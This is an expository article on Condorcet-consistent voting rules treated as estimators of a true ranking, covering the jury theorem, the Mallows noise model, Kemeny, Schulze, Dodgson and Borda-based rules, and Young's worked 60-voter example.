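# Condorcet-consistent voting rules and the recovery of the truly best alternative from noisy votes

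## Votes as noisy reports of a true ranking

A Condorcet-consistent voting rule elects the alternative that beats every other one in head-to-head majority votes, whenever such an alternative exists. These rules are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who applied probability theory to voting in a 1785 essay. Most arguments for them are about fairness, since an alternative that a majority prefers to each of its rivals has a strong claim to win. Condorcet also supposed that one alternative really is the best, that voters try to pick it out but sometimes get it wrong, and that a good way of counting votes recovers it despite their mistakes. How well Condorcet-consistent rules do this depends on how many votes there are and what sort of mistakes the voters make.

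### Compromise and estimation

Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of elections. In the first, voters want different things, modelling where their preferences came from is pointless, and the election is a search for a compromise that serves the group's combined welfare. In the second, some candidates are better than others in an absolute sense, independently of anyone's opinion, and each vote is a noisy estimate of that quality. Young (1995), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, associates the compromise view with the economist Kenneth Arrow and modern social choice theory, and the estimation view with Condorcet, whose voters disagree only because they make errors of judgement.

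A large practical advantage of the estimation view is that it gives a standard for comparing voting rules. If there is a right answer, one rule is better than another when it is more likely to return it. Theorists who treat voting as compromise usually compare rules by axioms instead, such as the requirement that duplicating every vote leave the outcome unchanged. Arrow proved in 1951 that some natural combinations of axioms cannot be satisfied together, and specialists still do not agree on a best rule, as *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) notes in its survey of the field. Young shows in *Optimal Group Decisions* that the two views lead to the same method under suitable conditions.

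Political philosophers make nearly the same distinction between "epistemic" democrats, who want elections to track the truth, and "procedural" democrats, who think a fair procedure makes an outcome right. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, point out that this disagreement has no practical consequence when there are two options, because almost everyone on both sides recommends majority rule. With three or more options, the two sides' recommendations differ.

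### Where a true ranking is plausible

The true ranking is the hidden, correct order of the alternatives, and its first member is the true best. Whether a true ranking exists depends on the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) requires only that the standard of correctness exist independently of the vote. Its examples include a defendant who either committed the crime or did not, and a panel of climate scientists predicting the average surface temperature in 2100, which can later be measured.

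Crowdsourcing, where many people recruited online answer the same question, offers cleaner cases. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) starts with the example of EteRNA, an online game in which thousands of players design RNA molecules meant to fold into stable shapes. A laboratory can synthesise only a few designs a week, so the players vote on which to try, and synthesis then shows which of those fold well. Researchers have also built datasets from questions with known answers. In *SP-Rank* (2026), participants rank four or five items at a time from longer lists in geography, movies and paintings, and the researchers compare the pooled result with a ground-truth order of 36 or 50 items.

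In other cases, it is less clear that votes report a true ranking. A judgement of taste may only express a desire, which can't be correct or incorrect. The right amount for a parliament to spend on hospitals depends on moral facts as well as empirical ones, and philosophers dispute whether moral facts exist. In a presidential election, the question itself may be unclear, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because voters have not agreed whether to name the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences.

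Assuming that a true ranking exists is a stronger assumption than assuming that quality is objective. Objective quality may have several dimensions, and *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* considers the possibility that the true comparisons between alternatives then form a cycle. Suppose one camera counts as better than another when it wins on at least two of three criteria. Camera x can then be better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, even with no measurement error.

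### Two options: Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that there are two options, that each voter picks the correct one with the same probability p, greater than 1/2, and that the voters' errors are independent. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the (odd) number of voters and tends to 1.

If 11 voters are each right with probability p = 0.6, the probability that at least six of them are right, and so the majority is right, is 0.753. List and Goodin calculate that this probability rises to 0.926 with 51 voters and 0.979 with 101. How fast it rises depends heavily on p. For the majority to be right more than 80% of the time takes 17 voters at p = 0.6, 71 at p = 0.55 and 1,771 at p = 0.51, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*. The effect reverses when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.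 At p = 0.4, the majority of 11 voters is right with probability 0.247, and adding voters lowers that probability further.

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports that, under independence and mild regularity conditions, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 as the number of voters grows even if voters differ in competence, as long as their average competence stays above one half. However, accuracy is no longer guaranteed to improve steadily, because adding a voter who is much less competent than the existing ones can lower it.

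The independence assumption is the more serious problem. Even voters who never speak to each other read the same newspapers and hear the same witnesses, so one misleading witness misleads many of them at once. One repair is to treat the shared evidence as random, and to assume that voters err independently given the evidence and that it helps them at least as often as it hinders them. Majority voting then still becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, but its accuracy approaches a limit below 1. This limit is the probability that the evidence points towards the truth, plus half the probability that it favours neither alternative. Nearly all the results about rankings in later sections assume independent errors, and the limit applies to them as well.

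### Three or more options: pairwise majorities and cycles

Condorcet extended the idea by breaking a choice among many alternatives into comparisons of two. Each voter ranks all the alternatives, and abc means the ranking with a first, b second and c third. For any pair, the pairwise majority is the side that more voters favour, and the margin is the difference between the two counts. An alternative that wins all its pairwise votes is the Condorcet winner.

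There may not be one. The economist Peyton Young used an example with 13 voters that will come back several times:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | abc |
| 5 | bca |
| 2 | cab |

Alternative a beats b by 8 votes to 5, since the six abc voters and the two cab voters all rank a above b. Likewise, b beats c by 11 to 2, but c beats a by 7 to 6. The margins are 3, 9 and 1, and the majorities form a cycle, with a over b, b over c and c over a, even though each voter's own ranking is orderly. If just one of the bca voters had written bac, a would have beaten c by 7 to 6 and been the Condorcet winner.

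A cycle is an awkward fact about what the group wants on the compromise view, but evidence of error on the estimation view. A true ranking contains no cycles, so at least one of the three majorities must be wrong. Such an error is unsurprising with so few voters. If each of 13 people independently orders a pair correctly with probability 0.6, the majority still gets that pair wrong about 23% of the time. Working out which majority is most likely wrong requires a model of how the errors arise.

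### Noise models and the Mallows model

A noise model gives, for each possible true ranking, the probability of each vote that a voter might cast. With three alternatives there are six rankings, so a noise model is a six-by-six table in which each row adds up to 1. If the votes are independent, the probability of an election is the product of the probabilities of its votes.

Condorcet's own noise model is the most direct extension of the jury theorem. It is now usually called the Mallows model, after the statistician Colin Mallows, who studied it in 1957. As Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) describe it in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, a voter judges each pair of alternatives correctly with probability p, between 1/2 and 1, independently of the other pairs. If the judgements form a ranking, that ranking is the vote. If they contain a cycle, the voter discards them all and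 starts again.

Let the true ranking be abc and let p be 0.6. Three pairwise judgements can come out in eight ways. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. A particular pattern with one error has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, one with two errors 0.096, and the pattern with three errors 0.064. Two of the eight patterns are cycles. The cycle a over b, b over c, c over a contains one error, and the opposite cycle contains two, so the voter has to start again with probability 0.144 + 0.096 = 0.24. Dividing the other six probabilities by the remaining 0.76 gives the model:

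| Vote | Pairs in the wrong order | Number of wrong pairs (d) | Probability before discarding cycles | Probability in the Mallows model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | none | 0 | 0.216 | 27/95 = 0.284 |
| acb | b and c | 1 | 0.144 | 18/95 = 0.189 |
| bac | a and b | 1 | 0.144 | 18/95 = 0.189 |
| bca | a and b, a and c | 2 | 0.096 | 12/95 = 0.126 |
| cab | a and c, b and c | 2 | 0.096 | 12/95 = 0.126 |
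| cba | all three | 3 | 0.064 | 8/95 = 0.084 |

The Kendall tau distance d between two rankings is the number of pairs of alternatives they order differently. Each disagreement with the true ranking multiplies a vote's probability by the same factor, here 2/3, which is why the numerators run 27, 18, 12, 8. In general the factor is phi = (1-p)/p, and a vote at distance d from the true ranking has probability phi^d divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This constant doesn't depend on the true ranking. Nearly every vote matches the true ranking when phi is close to 0, and all rankings are about equally likely when phi is close to 1.

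Discarding the cycles makes votes more accurate about a and c, but not about the other two pairs. The rows in which a stands above b add up to 57/95, exactly 0.6, and b stands above c equally often. But a stands above c with probability 63/95, or 0.663. The likelier of the two cycles puts c over a, so discarding both removes more wrong judgements about that pair than right ones. In general, according to a proposition in *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), voters order neighbours in the true ranking correctly with probability 1/(1+phi), which equals p, and any given pair correctly with probability above 1/2.

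Under Mallows noise, each pair of alternatives is a two-option election with competent voters, so the jury theorem applies to it. Given enough votes, all the pairwise majorities are correct, there are no cycles, and the truly best alternative is the Condorcet winner. This is the basic reason to expect Condorcet-consistent rules to select it.

The procedure is hard to believe as a description of how people rank things. At p = 0.6, a voter would have to abandon about 60% of attempts with four alternatives and about 87% with five. This matters little, because Procaccia and colleagues also analyse a version in which separate groups of voters judge separate pairs. Nobody has to produce a ranking in that version, so nothing is discarded, and a given number of disagreements with the truth carries the same relative weight as in the original. The assumption that p is the same for every voter and every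 pair matters more. Conitzer and Sandholm mention a long-standing variant in which p rises with the distance between two alternatives in the true ranking, but noise can also be uneven in much less convenient ways.

### What counts as finding the truth

"Finding the truth" can mean recovering the whole true ranking or only its first member, depending on what the result is for. EteRNA's biochemists will use a single molecule, so they don't need the order of the designs below the best one, whereas a search engine has to get the order of its results right. Recovering the whole ranking is harder. In the table above, a single voter reports the entire true ranking with probability 0.284 but puts the true best first with probability 45/95, or 0.474.

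The alternative most likely to be the true best may also differ from the one at the top of the most likely ranking. The probability that a is the true best is the sum of the probabilities of all rankings that begin with a, and with m alternatives there are (m-1)! of those. One alternative may head the single most likely ranking while another has a higher total from many less likely rankings.

We can also demand more or less of a rule. Caragiannis and colleagues ask how many votes a rule needs to return the true ranking with probability at least 1-ε, for a small ε, whatever the true ranking is. In a crowdsourcing project, collecting more votes takes more time and money. A weaker demand is accuracy in the limit, which requires only that the probability of the right answer tend to 1 as the number of votes grows, however slowly.

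These standards can differ greatly. Suppose each voter names one of three options, choosing the correct one with probability 0.34 and each wrong one with probability 0.33. List and Goodin prove that electing the option with the most votes is accurate in the limit here, because each voter is slightly more likely to name the correct option than either wrong one. But with 1,001 voters, the correct option wins outright with probability only 0.489. If the probabilities are instead 0.5 for the correct option and 0.3 and 0.2 for the wrong ones, then with just 51 voters the correct option wins outright with probability 0.937.

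Accuracy in the limit is still a useful requirement. Calculating how many votes are needed requires a fully specified noise model, and in practice nobody knows the noise that precisely. However, a rule can be accurate in the limit for a whole family of noise models. If a rule is not accurate in the limit, adding more voters will not fix the problem.

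## What Condorcet consistency requires and which rules satisfy it

A profile is the complete list of votes in an election. A voting rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner, and no other alternative, on every profile that has one. Zwicker (2016), in *Introduction to the Theory of Voting* in the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, calls such rules "Condorcet extensions" because they extend pairwise majority voting to profiles with no Condorcet winner. An alternative that ties with one rival and beats all the others is only a weak Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet-consistent rule need not elect it.

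Condorcet consistency constrains a rule only when the profile has a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, the rule may elect any alternative. For example, a rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and otherwise the alternative whose name comes first in the alphabet, is Condorcet-consistent.

Sequential majority comparison is a less artificial case, and legislatures use something like it for amendments. The alternatives enter in a fixed order, and the winner of each majority vote meets the next alternative. A Condorcet winner wins wherever it enters. But in the earlier profile of 13 voters (6 abc, 5 bca, 2 cab), the majorities form a cycle, so whoever sets the order chooses the winner. If a and b meet first, a wins and then loses to c. If b and c meet first, b wins and then loses to a. If c and a meet first, c wins and then loses to b.

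With only two alternatives, all the rules in this section, including those that are not Condorcet-consistent, reduce to majority rule, so Condorcet's jury theorem supports them equally. With three or more, two Condorcet-consistent rules can differ in accuracy only because of profiles without a Condorcet winner. Such profiles become rare under Mallows noise as the number of votes grows, but not under every kind of noise.

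### Rules based on pairwise majorities

In the 13-voter cycle, a beats b by a margin of 3, b beats c by 9, and c beats a by 1.

Copeland's rule counts how many rivals each alternative beats and elects the one with the highest count. Among m alternatives, a Condorcet winner beats all m-1 rivals and no other alternative can match that, so the rule is Condorcet-consistent. In the cycle, each alternative beats one rival, so all three tie. The rule does not use margins, so b's 11–2 win over c counts the same as c's 7–6 win over a. Slater's rule, which returns the ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities, does not use margins either. It leaves abc, bca and cab tied, since each contradicts one majority.

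Minimax elects the alternative whose worst pairwise result is least bad. The worst result for a is a loss by 1, for b it is a loss by 3, and for c it is a loss by 9, so a wins. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only alternative whose worst result is a win, so minimax elects it.

Kemeny's rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, returns the full ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the votes, which means the fewest disagreements summed over all voters and all pairs. The ranking abc disagrees with the 5 voters who put b above a, the 2 who put c above b and the 7 who put c above a, for a total of 14. The total for bca is 16, and the other four rankings have totals between 17 and 25. Kemeny's rule therefore returns abc and elects a.

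The ranked pairs method, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest. It locks in each one unless that would create a cycle with those already locked. Here it locks b over c, then a over b. It skips c over a because that would complete a cycle, so the result is again abc.

Schulze's method compares chains of majorities. The strength of a chain is its smallest margin, and the method ranks x above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x. The chain from a to c through b has margins 3 and 9, so its strength is 3. The strongest chain from c to a is the direct one, with strength 1. The strongest chain from a to b has strength 3, and the strongest from b to a, through c, has strength 1. So a ranks above both rivals. Fischer, Hudry and Niedermeier, in the handbook's chapter on rules that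 use margins, report that the Wikimedia Foundation and several Pirate Parties use this method for internal elections. Schulze designed it partly to repair a flaw in minimax, which can elect an alternative that loses to every rival if its losses are narrow and the rivals beat one another by large margins in a cycle.

Minimax, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze all elect a for the same reason. When three alternatives form a cycle and the margins differ, each rule in effect discards the narrowest majority, here c over a, and accepts the other two. This is a reasonable guess about which majority is wrong if every pair is equally hard to judge, but it is less clearly reasonable if some pairs are harder than others. With four alternatives, the rules can also elect different winners.

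### Why Kemeny's rule puts a Condorcet winner first

Kemeny's rule chooses among whole rankings without first checking for a Condorcet winner, so its Condorcet consistency needs a proof. Suppose that w is the Condorcet winner and that some ranking places another alternative x immediately above w. Swapping the two leaves the order of every other pair unchanged because they are adjacent. On this pair, the new ranking disagrees with the voters who put x above w, but no longer disagrees with the larger group who put w above x. Its total number of disagreements is therefore lower by exactly the margin of w over x, so the original was not a Kemeny ranking, which must have the smallest total. No alternative can therefore be immediately above w in a Kemeny ranking, so w comes first.

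In the 13-voter example, if one of the bca voters writes bac instead, a becomes the Condorcet winner. The ranking bac then has 8 disagreements over a and b, 6 over a and c, and 2 over b and c, for a total of 16. Swapping b and a gives abc, which has 5 + 6 + 2 = 13 disagreements. This is 3 fewer, which equals a's margin over b.

Ranked pairs and Schulze's method are also Condorcet consistent. No majority prefers another alternative to a Condorcet winner, so ranked pairs never locks in a defeat of the Condorcet winner. The Condorcet winner's wins therefore can't complete a cycle, and ranked pairs locks in all of them. Under Schulze's method, any chain from another alternative to the Condorcet winner ends with a comparison that the Condorcet winner wins. This last link has a negative margin, so the chain is weaker than the Condorcet winner's direct win over that alternative.

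The rules differ in how hard they are to compute. For minimax and Schulze, the number of steps grows as a low power of the number of alternatives. The same is true of ranked pairs if a fixed order breaks ties between equal margins, but deciding whether an alternative could win under some way of breaking the ties is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with four voters. Moderate problems are still manageable, because an algorithm can build up Kemeny rankings from those for subsets of the alternatives. Twenty alternatives have about a million subsets, compared with about 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings.

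### Rules based on the distance to a Condorcet winner

Another way to deal with a cycle is to measure how close each alternative is to being a Condorcet winner. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed such a rule in an 1876 pamphlet. An alternative's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps of adjacent alternatives in voters' rankings that would make it the Condorcet winner, and the alternative with the lowest score wins. In the 13-voter cycle, a needs one swap. If one bca voter exchanges c and a, then a beats c by 7 to 6. Alternative b needs two swaps and c needs five.

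Peyton Young's 1977 rule elects the alternative that needs the fewest voters removed to become at least a weak Condorcet winner, with the remaining votes unchanged. Removing one bca voter leaves a and c tied at 6–6, so a needs one removal, while b needs three and c needs nine. A stricter version requires an outright Condorcet winner, which raises these numbers to 2, 4 and 10 for a, b and c.

Tideman simplified Dodgson's rule by adding up the margins of each alternative's losses and electing the alternative with the smallest sum. In a cycle of three, each alternative loses only once, so the sum equals the margin of its worst loss, which is what minimax uses. With more alternatives the two can differ, because an alternative may lose several times.

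| Rule | What it counts | a | b | c | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Rivals beaten (most wins) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Three-way tie |
| Minimax | Margin of the worst loss (least wins) | 1 | 3 | 9 | a |
| Kemeny | Disagreements of the best ranking with this alternative first (fewest wins) | 14 | 16 | 22 | a |
| Dodgson | Swaps needed (fewest wins) | 1 | 2 | 5 | a |
| Young | Voters removed (fewest wins) | 1 | 3 | 9 | a |
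| Tideman's simplified Dodgson | Sum of losing margins (smallest wins) | 1 | 3 | 9 | a |

Dodgson's, Young's and Tideman's rules are all Condorcet-consistent, since a Condorcet winner scores zero and every other alternative scores more. However, replacing each vote with several identical copies can change the winner under Dodgson's rule. This is a defect in an estimator of the truth, because copying every vote k times raises the likelihood of every possible true ranking to the kth power, which does not change their order.

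Tideman's version does not have this defect. It is also easy to compute, whereas finding a Dodgson winner is NP-hard. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* shows that Tideman's rule approximates the Kemeny winner to within a factor of two.

### Why no positional scoring rule is Condorcet-consistent

Many familiar rules score alternatives by their positions in each vote instead of comparing them in pairs. A positional scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each position, never fewer for a higher position and always more for first than for last, and adds up each alternative's points. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for any other. The Borda count, proposed by Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, gives m-1 points for first place, m-2 for second, and so on down to zero for last.

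In the 13-voter cycle, plurality elects a, which has 6 first places against 5 for b and 2 for c. Borda elects b, with 16 points against 14 for a and 9 for c. Neither result breaks the requirement, because this profile has no Condorcet winner. Caragiannis and colleagues give a profile of 11 votes that does have one:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | abc |
| 2 | bac |
| 3 | bca |
| 2 | cab |

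Here a beats both b and c by 6 votes to 5, so a is the Condorcet winner. But b has more first places than a (5 to 4) and more places in the top two (9 to 8).

Let a first place be worth w1 points, a second place w2 and a third place w3. Alternative a has 4 first places, 4 second places and 3 third places, so it scores 4w1 + 4w2 + 3w3. Alternative b has 5, 4 and 2, so it scores 5w1 + 4w2 + 2w3. Alternative b therefore leads a by w1 - w3, which is positive for every scoring rule. Alternative c has only 2 first places and 3 second places, and scores lower than both. So every positional scoring rule for three alternatives elects b instead of a, the Condorcet winner.

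The argument extends to any larger number of alternatives. If the extra ones are added at the bottom of every vote, in the same order, a is still the Condorcet winner and b is still ahead of it by w1 - w3. Some rules for four or more alternatives give equal points to the first three places, so a and b tie. These rules also fail, because Condorcet consistency requires a to win alone. The mathematician Peter Fishburn had already shown in 1974 that no scoring rule is Condorcet-consistent.

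Margins explain the result. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) uses a centred Borda score, the sum of an alternative's margins against all its rivals, with losses counted as negative. This score ranks the alternatives exactly as the ordinary Borda count does. In the 11-vote profile, a beats b and c by 1 each and scores 2, while b loses to a by 1 but beats c by 7 and scores 6. Borda ranks b above a because b's large win over c outweighs its narrow loss to a.

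Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the votes about c carry information about which of a and b is better. On the estimation view, they may. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, concludes that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best alternative than Condorcet's criterion does.

Instant-runoff voting, which many electoral reformers favour, also fails Condorcet consistency, though it is not a positional scoring rule. It repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places until one has a majority. Suppose that everyone ranks a second and that b, c and d each come first for about a third of the voters. About two thirds of the voters prefer a to any given rival, so a is the Condorcet winner, but it is eliminated in the first round because it has no first places. Something similar may have happened in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington,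 Vermont. Instant-runoff voting elected Kiss, while Wright had the most first places, and one analysis that Zwicker cites argued that a third candidate, Montroll, was the Condorcet winner.

### Making the Borda count Condorcet-consistent

Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, so it is Condorcet-consistent by construction. In the 13-voter cycle, which has no Condorcet winner, it elects the Borda winner, b. None of the other rules in the table above elects b.

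Other rules use Borda scores to eliminate alternatives in rounds, recalculating the scores each time. Baldwin's rule removes the alternative with the lowest score. Nanson's rule removes every alternative whose score is below average (some versions also remove those at the average). The average centred score is zero, because every win for one alternative is an equal loss for another. A Condorcet winner has only positive margins, so its score is above average in every round and neither rule eliminates it.

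Goto and Nakada determine exactly which elimination rules of this kind are Condorcet-consistent, and find that consistency sets a sharp upper limit on which alternatives a round may remove. They also cite Smith's 1973 result that Borda scores are the only positional scores with which elimination guarantees Condorcet consistency. Instant-runoff voting eliminates by plurality score, so it is not Condorcet-consistent.

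Baldwin's and Nanson's rules both elect a in the 13-voter cycle. They remove c first, and a then beats b by 8 votes to 5. But the two rules can disagree, even with three alternatives. If the two smaller groups swap sizes, there are 6 abc, 2 bca and 5 cab voters. Then a beats b by 9, b beats c by 3, and c still beats a by 1. The centred scores are 8 for a, -6 for b and -2 for c. Nanson's rule removes b and c together and elects a. Baldwin's rule removes only b, and c then wins by beating a by 7 votes to 6. Minimax, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze also elect a, because c's majority over a is again the narrowest.

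### Consistency for whole rankings

Recovering the whole true ranking requires more than getting first place right. Caragiannis and colleagues define a corresponding property for rules that return rankings. A ranking rule is pairwise-majority consistent if it returns the majority order whenever the pairwise majorities contain no ties or cycles.

This property constrains the whole output, while Condorcet consistency constrains only the top. But this property applies to fewer profiles, because a Condorcet winner can exist while the alternatives below it form a cycle. So neither property implies the other.

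Minimax satisfies only the weaker requirement. Suppose it ranks alternatives by their worst pairwise results, and that of 11 voters, 5 vote abc, 5 vote cab and 1 votes bac. Alternative a beats b by 10 to 1 and c by 6 to 5, and b beats c by 6 to 5, so the majority order is abc. However, b's worst result is a loss by 9 and c's is a loss by only 1, so minimax ranks the alternatives acb, with the right winner but the other two in the wrong order.

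Conversely, a rule can be pairwise-majority consistent without always ranking the Condorcet winner first. One example is the rule that returns the majority order when there is one and the Borda ranking otherwise. Suppose a beats each of b, c and d by 1, while b beats c by 9, c beats d by 1 and d beats b by 1. Some profile has these margins, because a theorem of Debord's guarantees one whenever the margins are all odd or all even. Since b, c and d form a cycle, there is no majority order and the rule uses the Borda ranking. The centred Borda score of a is 3 and that of b is 7, so b comes first although a is the Condorcet winner.

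We can get a pairwise-majority consistent ranking from any Condorcet-consistent rule by applying it repeatedly. Each time, we delete the winner from every vote, and we continue until no alternatives are left. We then rank the alternatives in the order we removed them. Suppose the majority order is a1, a2, a3 and so on. Then a1 is the Condorcet winner, so the rule elects it first. Deleting a1 doesn't change how any voter orders the other alternatives, so the majorities among them stay the same. Now a2 beats every remaining alternative, so the rule elects it next, and the same argument applies at every later step.

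In the example with 11 voters, this procedure corrects the minimax ranking. It elects a, and after a is removed, b beats c by 6 to 5, which gives the ranking abc. Ranking by worst result failed because b's heavy loss to a still counted against b in the comparison with c.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that Kemeny, Slater, Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze do not need the repair. When the majorities form a complete order, that order agrees with the larger side on every pair. It therefore minimizes both disagreements with voters, as Kemeny requires, and contradicted majorities, as Slater requires. Under Copeland, the first alternative beats m-1 rivals, the second m-2, and so on, so sorting by wins reproduces the order. Ranked pairs locks in every majority, since they never conflict. Under Schulze, no chain of majorities leads from a lower alternative up to a higher one, so every direct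 win stands.

Kemeny's rule has a stronger property that covers both kinds of consistency. Truchon proved in 1998 that if every alternative in some group beats every alternative outside it, a Kemeny ranking places the whole group above the rest. When the group is a single Condorcet winner, this is Condorcet consistency. When there is a complete majority order, applying the property to the top one, the top two, the top three and so on yields the entire order. The property also applies to partly cyclic profiles. In the example where a narrowly beats b, c and d, Kemeny's rule puts a first and then ranks the other three as if a were absent.

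## The most likely ranking and the most probable best alternative

Under Mallows noise, Kemeny's rule always returns the ranking that, if true, would best explain the votes. But the alternative at the top of that ranking is not always the one most likely to be truly the best, even when it is the Condorcet winner.

### Kemeny's rule as a maximum likelihood estimate

The maximum likelihood estimate is the ranking under which the observed votes are most probable. In the Mallows model, a vote at distance d from the true ranking has probability phi^d/Z, where Z is the same for every true ranking. The probability of n independent votes is therefore phi^D/Z^n, where D is the total distance between the true ranking and the votes. Since phi is below 1, this probability is highest for the ranking with the smallest D, which is the ranking Kemeny's rule returns.

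In the 13-voter cycle, D is 14 for abc and 16 for bca, the next best ranking. The votes are therefore 1/phi^2 times as probable if abc is the true ranking as if bca is. This ratio is 2.25 at p = 0.6 and 1.08 at p = 0.51. Changing p within the range above 1/2 changes how strongly the votes favour abc, but not which ranking they favour, so Kemeny's rule gives the maximum likelihood ranking for every such p and can be used without knowing p.

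To go from "the votes are most probable under abc" to "abc is the most probable ranking given the votes", we also need to assume that all rankings were equally likely beforehand. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) lists this first among Condorcet's assumptions, and the probabilities in the rest of this section depend on it. The notes' other approach, finding the consensus closest to the votes, also leads to Kemeny's rule if closeness is measured by Kendall tau distance.

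Young credits Condorcet with a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking. Young also found that a Condorcet winner is not always the alternative most likely to be the best, although Condorcet believed it was.

### Young's example with 60 voters

Suppose 60 voters compare three alternatives. Alternative c beats both a and b by 31 to 29, and b beats a by 37 to 23. (This happens, for instance, if 29 voters rank bac, 23 rank cab and 8 rank cba.) So c is the Condorcet winner, but b has the highest Borda score, with 37 + 29 = 66 points against 62 for c and 52 for a.

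The probability that an alternative is the true best is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings it heads:

| True ranking | Total disagreements D | Probability at p = 0.52 | Probability at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cba | 81 | 29% | 61% |
| cab | 95 | 10% | 0.2% |
| bca | 83 | 25% | 27% |
| bac | 85 | 21% | 12% |
| acb | 97 | 8% | 0.1% |
| abc | 99 | 7% | 0.04% |

The most likely ranking is cba at both noise levels, as it must be. At p = 0.6, c is also the most probable best alternative, with 61% against 39% for b. But at p = 0.52, b is the most probable best alternative, with 46% against 39% for c. At this noise level, bca and bac are each less likely than cba, but together they are more likely than the two rankings that put c first.

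As p rises past 0.556, the most probable best alternative changes from the Borda winner b to the Condorcet winner c. The rankings headed by c have total likelihood proportional to phi^81 + phi^95, and those headed by b to phi^83 + phi^85. Dividing both by phi^81 and writing x for phi^2 gives 1 + x^7 for c and x + x^2 for b, so c is more probable than b exactly when 1 + x^7 exceeds x + x^2. The two sides are equal at x = 0.637, which corresponds to phi = 0.798 and p = 0.556. Alternative a is never the most probable.

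It may seem odd that b can be the better guess when a majority prefers c to b. To be the best, c has to be truly better than both a and b, and the votes barely support either claim. At p = 0.52, a majority of 31 to 29 is right with probability 54%. If we treat the comparisons as separate questions, both of c's wins are right with probability 0.54 × 0.54, or 29%. For b to be the best, its 37–23 win over a has to be right, which has probability 75%, and its narrow loss to c has to be wrong, which has probability 46%. Together these give 35%. (Both figures are lower than those from the table because this calculation leaves some probability for cycles, but their ratio is the same.)

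Votes about a therefore carry some information about whether b or c is best. The Borda count relies on this, but how much those votes should count depends on p. At p = 0.6, a 31–29 majority is right with probability 69%, so c's two wins are both right with probability 48%. Alternative b's win over a is almost certainly right, but b is best only if its loss to c is wrong, which has probability 31%.

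### Why the threshold depends on the number of votes

If every count in the example is multiplied by ten, c beats each rival by 310 to 290 and b beats a by 370 to 230. The proportions stay the same, but the threshold falls from about 0.556 to about 0.506. At p = 0.55 with 60 votes, b has a 50% probability of being the best alternative and c has 47%. With 600 votes, c's probability rises to 98%.

This is because b's lead depends on two fairly likely rankings together outweighing a more likely one. With ten times the votes, every D is ten times as large, so every likelihood ratio is raised to the tenth power. At p = 0.55, bca is 0.67 times as likely as cba with 60 votes, but only 0.018 times as likely with 600. The most likely ranking then contributes nearly all of the total likelihood, so the alternative it ranks first is also the most probable best.

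In the inequality, phi^10 replaces phi, so the lead now changes at phi^10 = 0.798, or phi = 0.978. Elkind and Shah point out in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* that k copies of a profile move any crossing point from phi to the kth root of phi. Since k can be as large as we like, there is no fixed level of noise beyond which the Borda winner is the most probable best for every size of electorate.

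Copying every vote never changes the most likely ranking, but it can change the most probable best alternative, because it can reorder the sums of likelihoods that determine it. If the copies really are further independent votes, the change is reasonable because they add evidence.

To choose between b and c in a real election, we would need an estimate of p, which the votes can provide. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) treats a Kemeny ranking as the true one and picks the phi under which the votes are most probable. In Young's example, the average voter disagrees with cba on 81/60 = 1.35 pairs. The Mallows model with three alternatives produces this average when phi is about 0.85, which makes p about 0.54. This is below the threshold of 0.556, so b is the better guess. The 600 votes give the same estimate of p, but it is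 well above their threshold of 0.506, so c is the better guess.

### High noise and the Borda count

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the high-noise result in Young's example holds in general. For any number of voters n and alternatives m, every most probable best alternative is a Borda winner when phi is below 1 but close enough to it.

The proof sets phi to 1 - ε, with ε very small, so phi^D is approximately 1 - εD. There are (m-1)! rankings with a given alternative at the top, and their total likelihood is approximately (m-1)! minus ε times the sum of their values of D. The alternative most likely to be best is therefore the one whose (m-1)! rankings have the smallest sum of disagreements.

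This sum can be worked out one pair at a time. For a pair that does not include a, half of the rankings headed by a have one order and half have the other, so the pair contributes n(m-1)!/2 disagreements whatever the votes are. For a pair of a and a rival, all (m-1)! rankings put a on top, so each disagrees with every voter who prefers the rival. Only the contributions from this second kind of pair differ between alternatives, so the sum is smallest for the alternative that voters least often place below its rivals, which is the one with the highest Borda score. In Young's example the sums are 83 + 85 = 168 for b, 176 for c and 196 for a, which is the Borda order.

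The approximation is close enough if its error is smaller than a Borda winner's lead. Borda scores are whole numbers, so the lead is at least one point, which corresponds to ε(m-1)!. The error is at most ε^2 × (m-1)! × 2^(nm(m-1)/2), which is smaller than the lead if ε is below 2^(-nm(m-1)/2).

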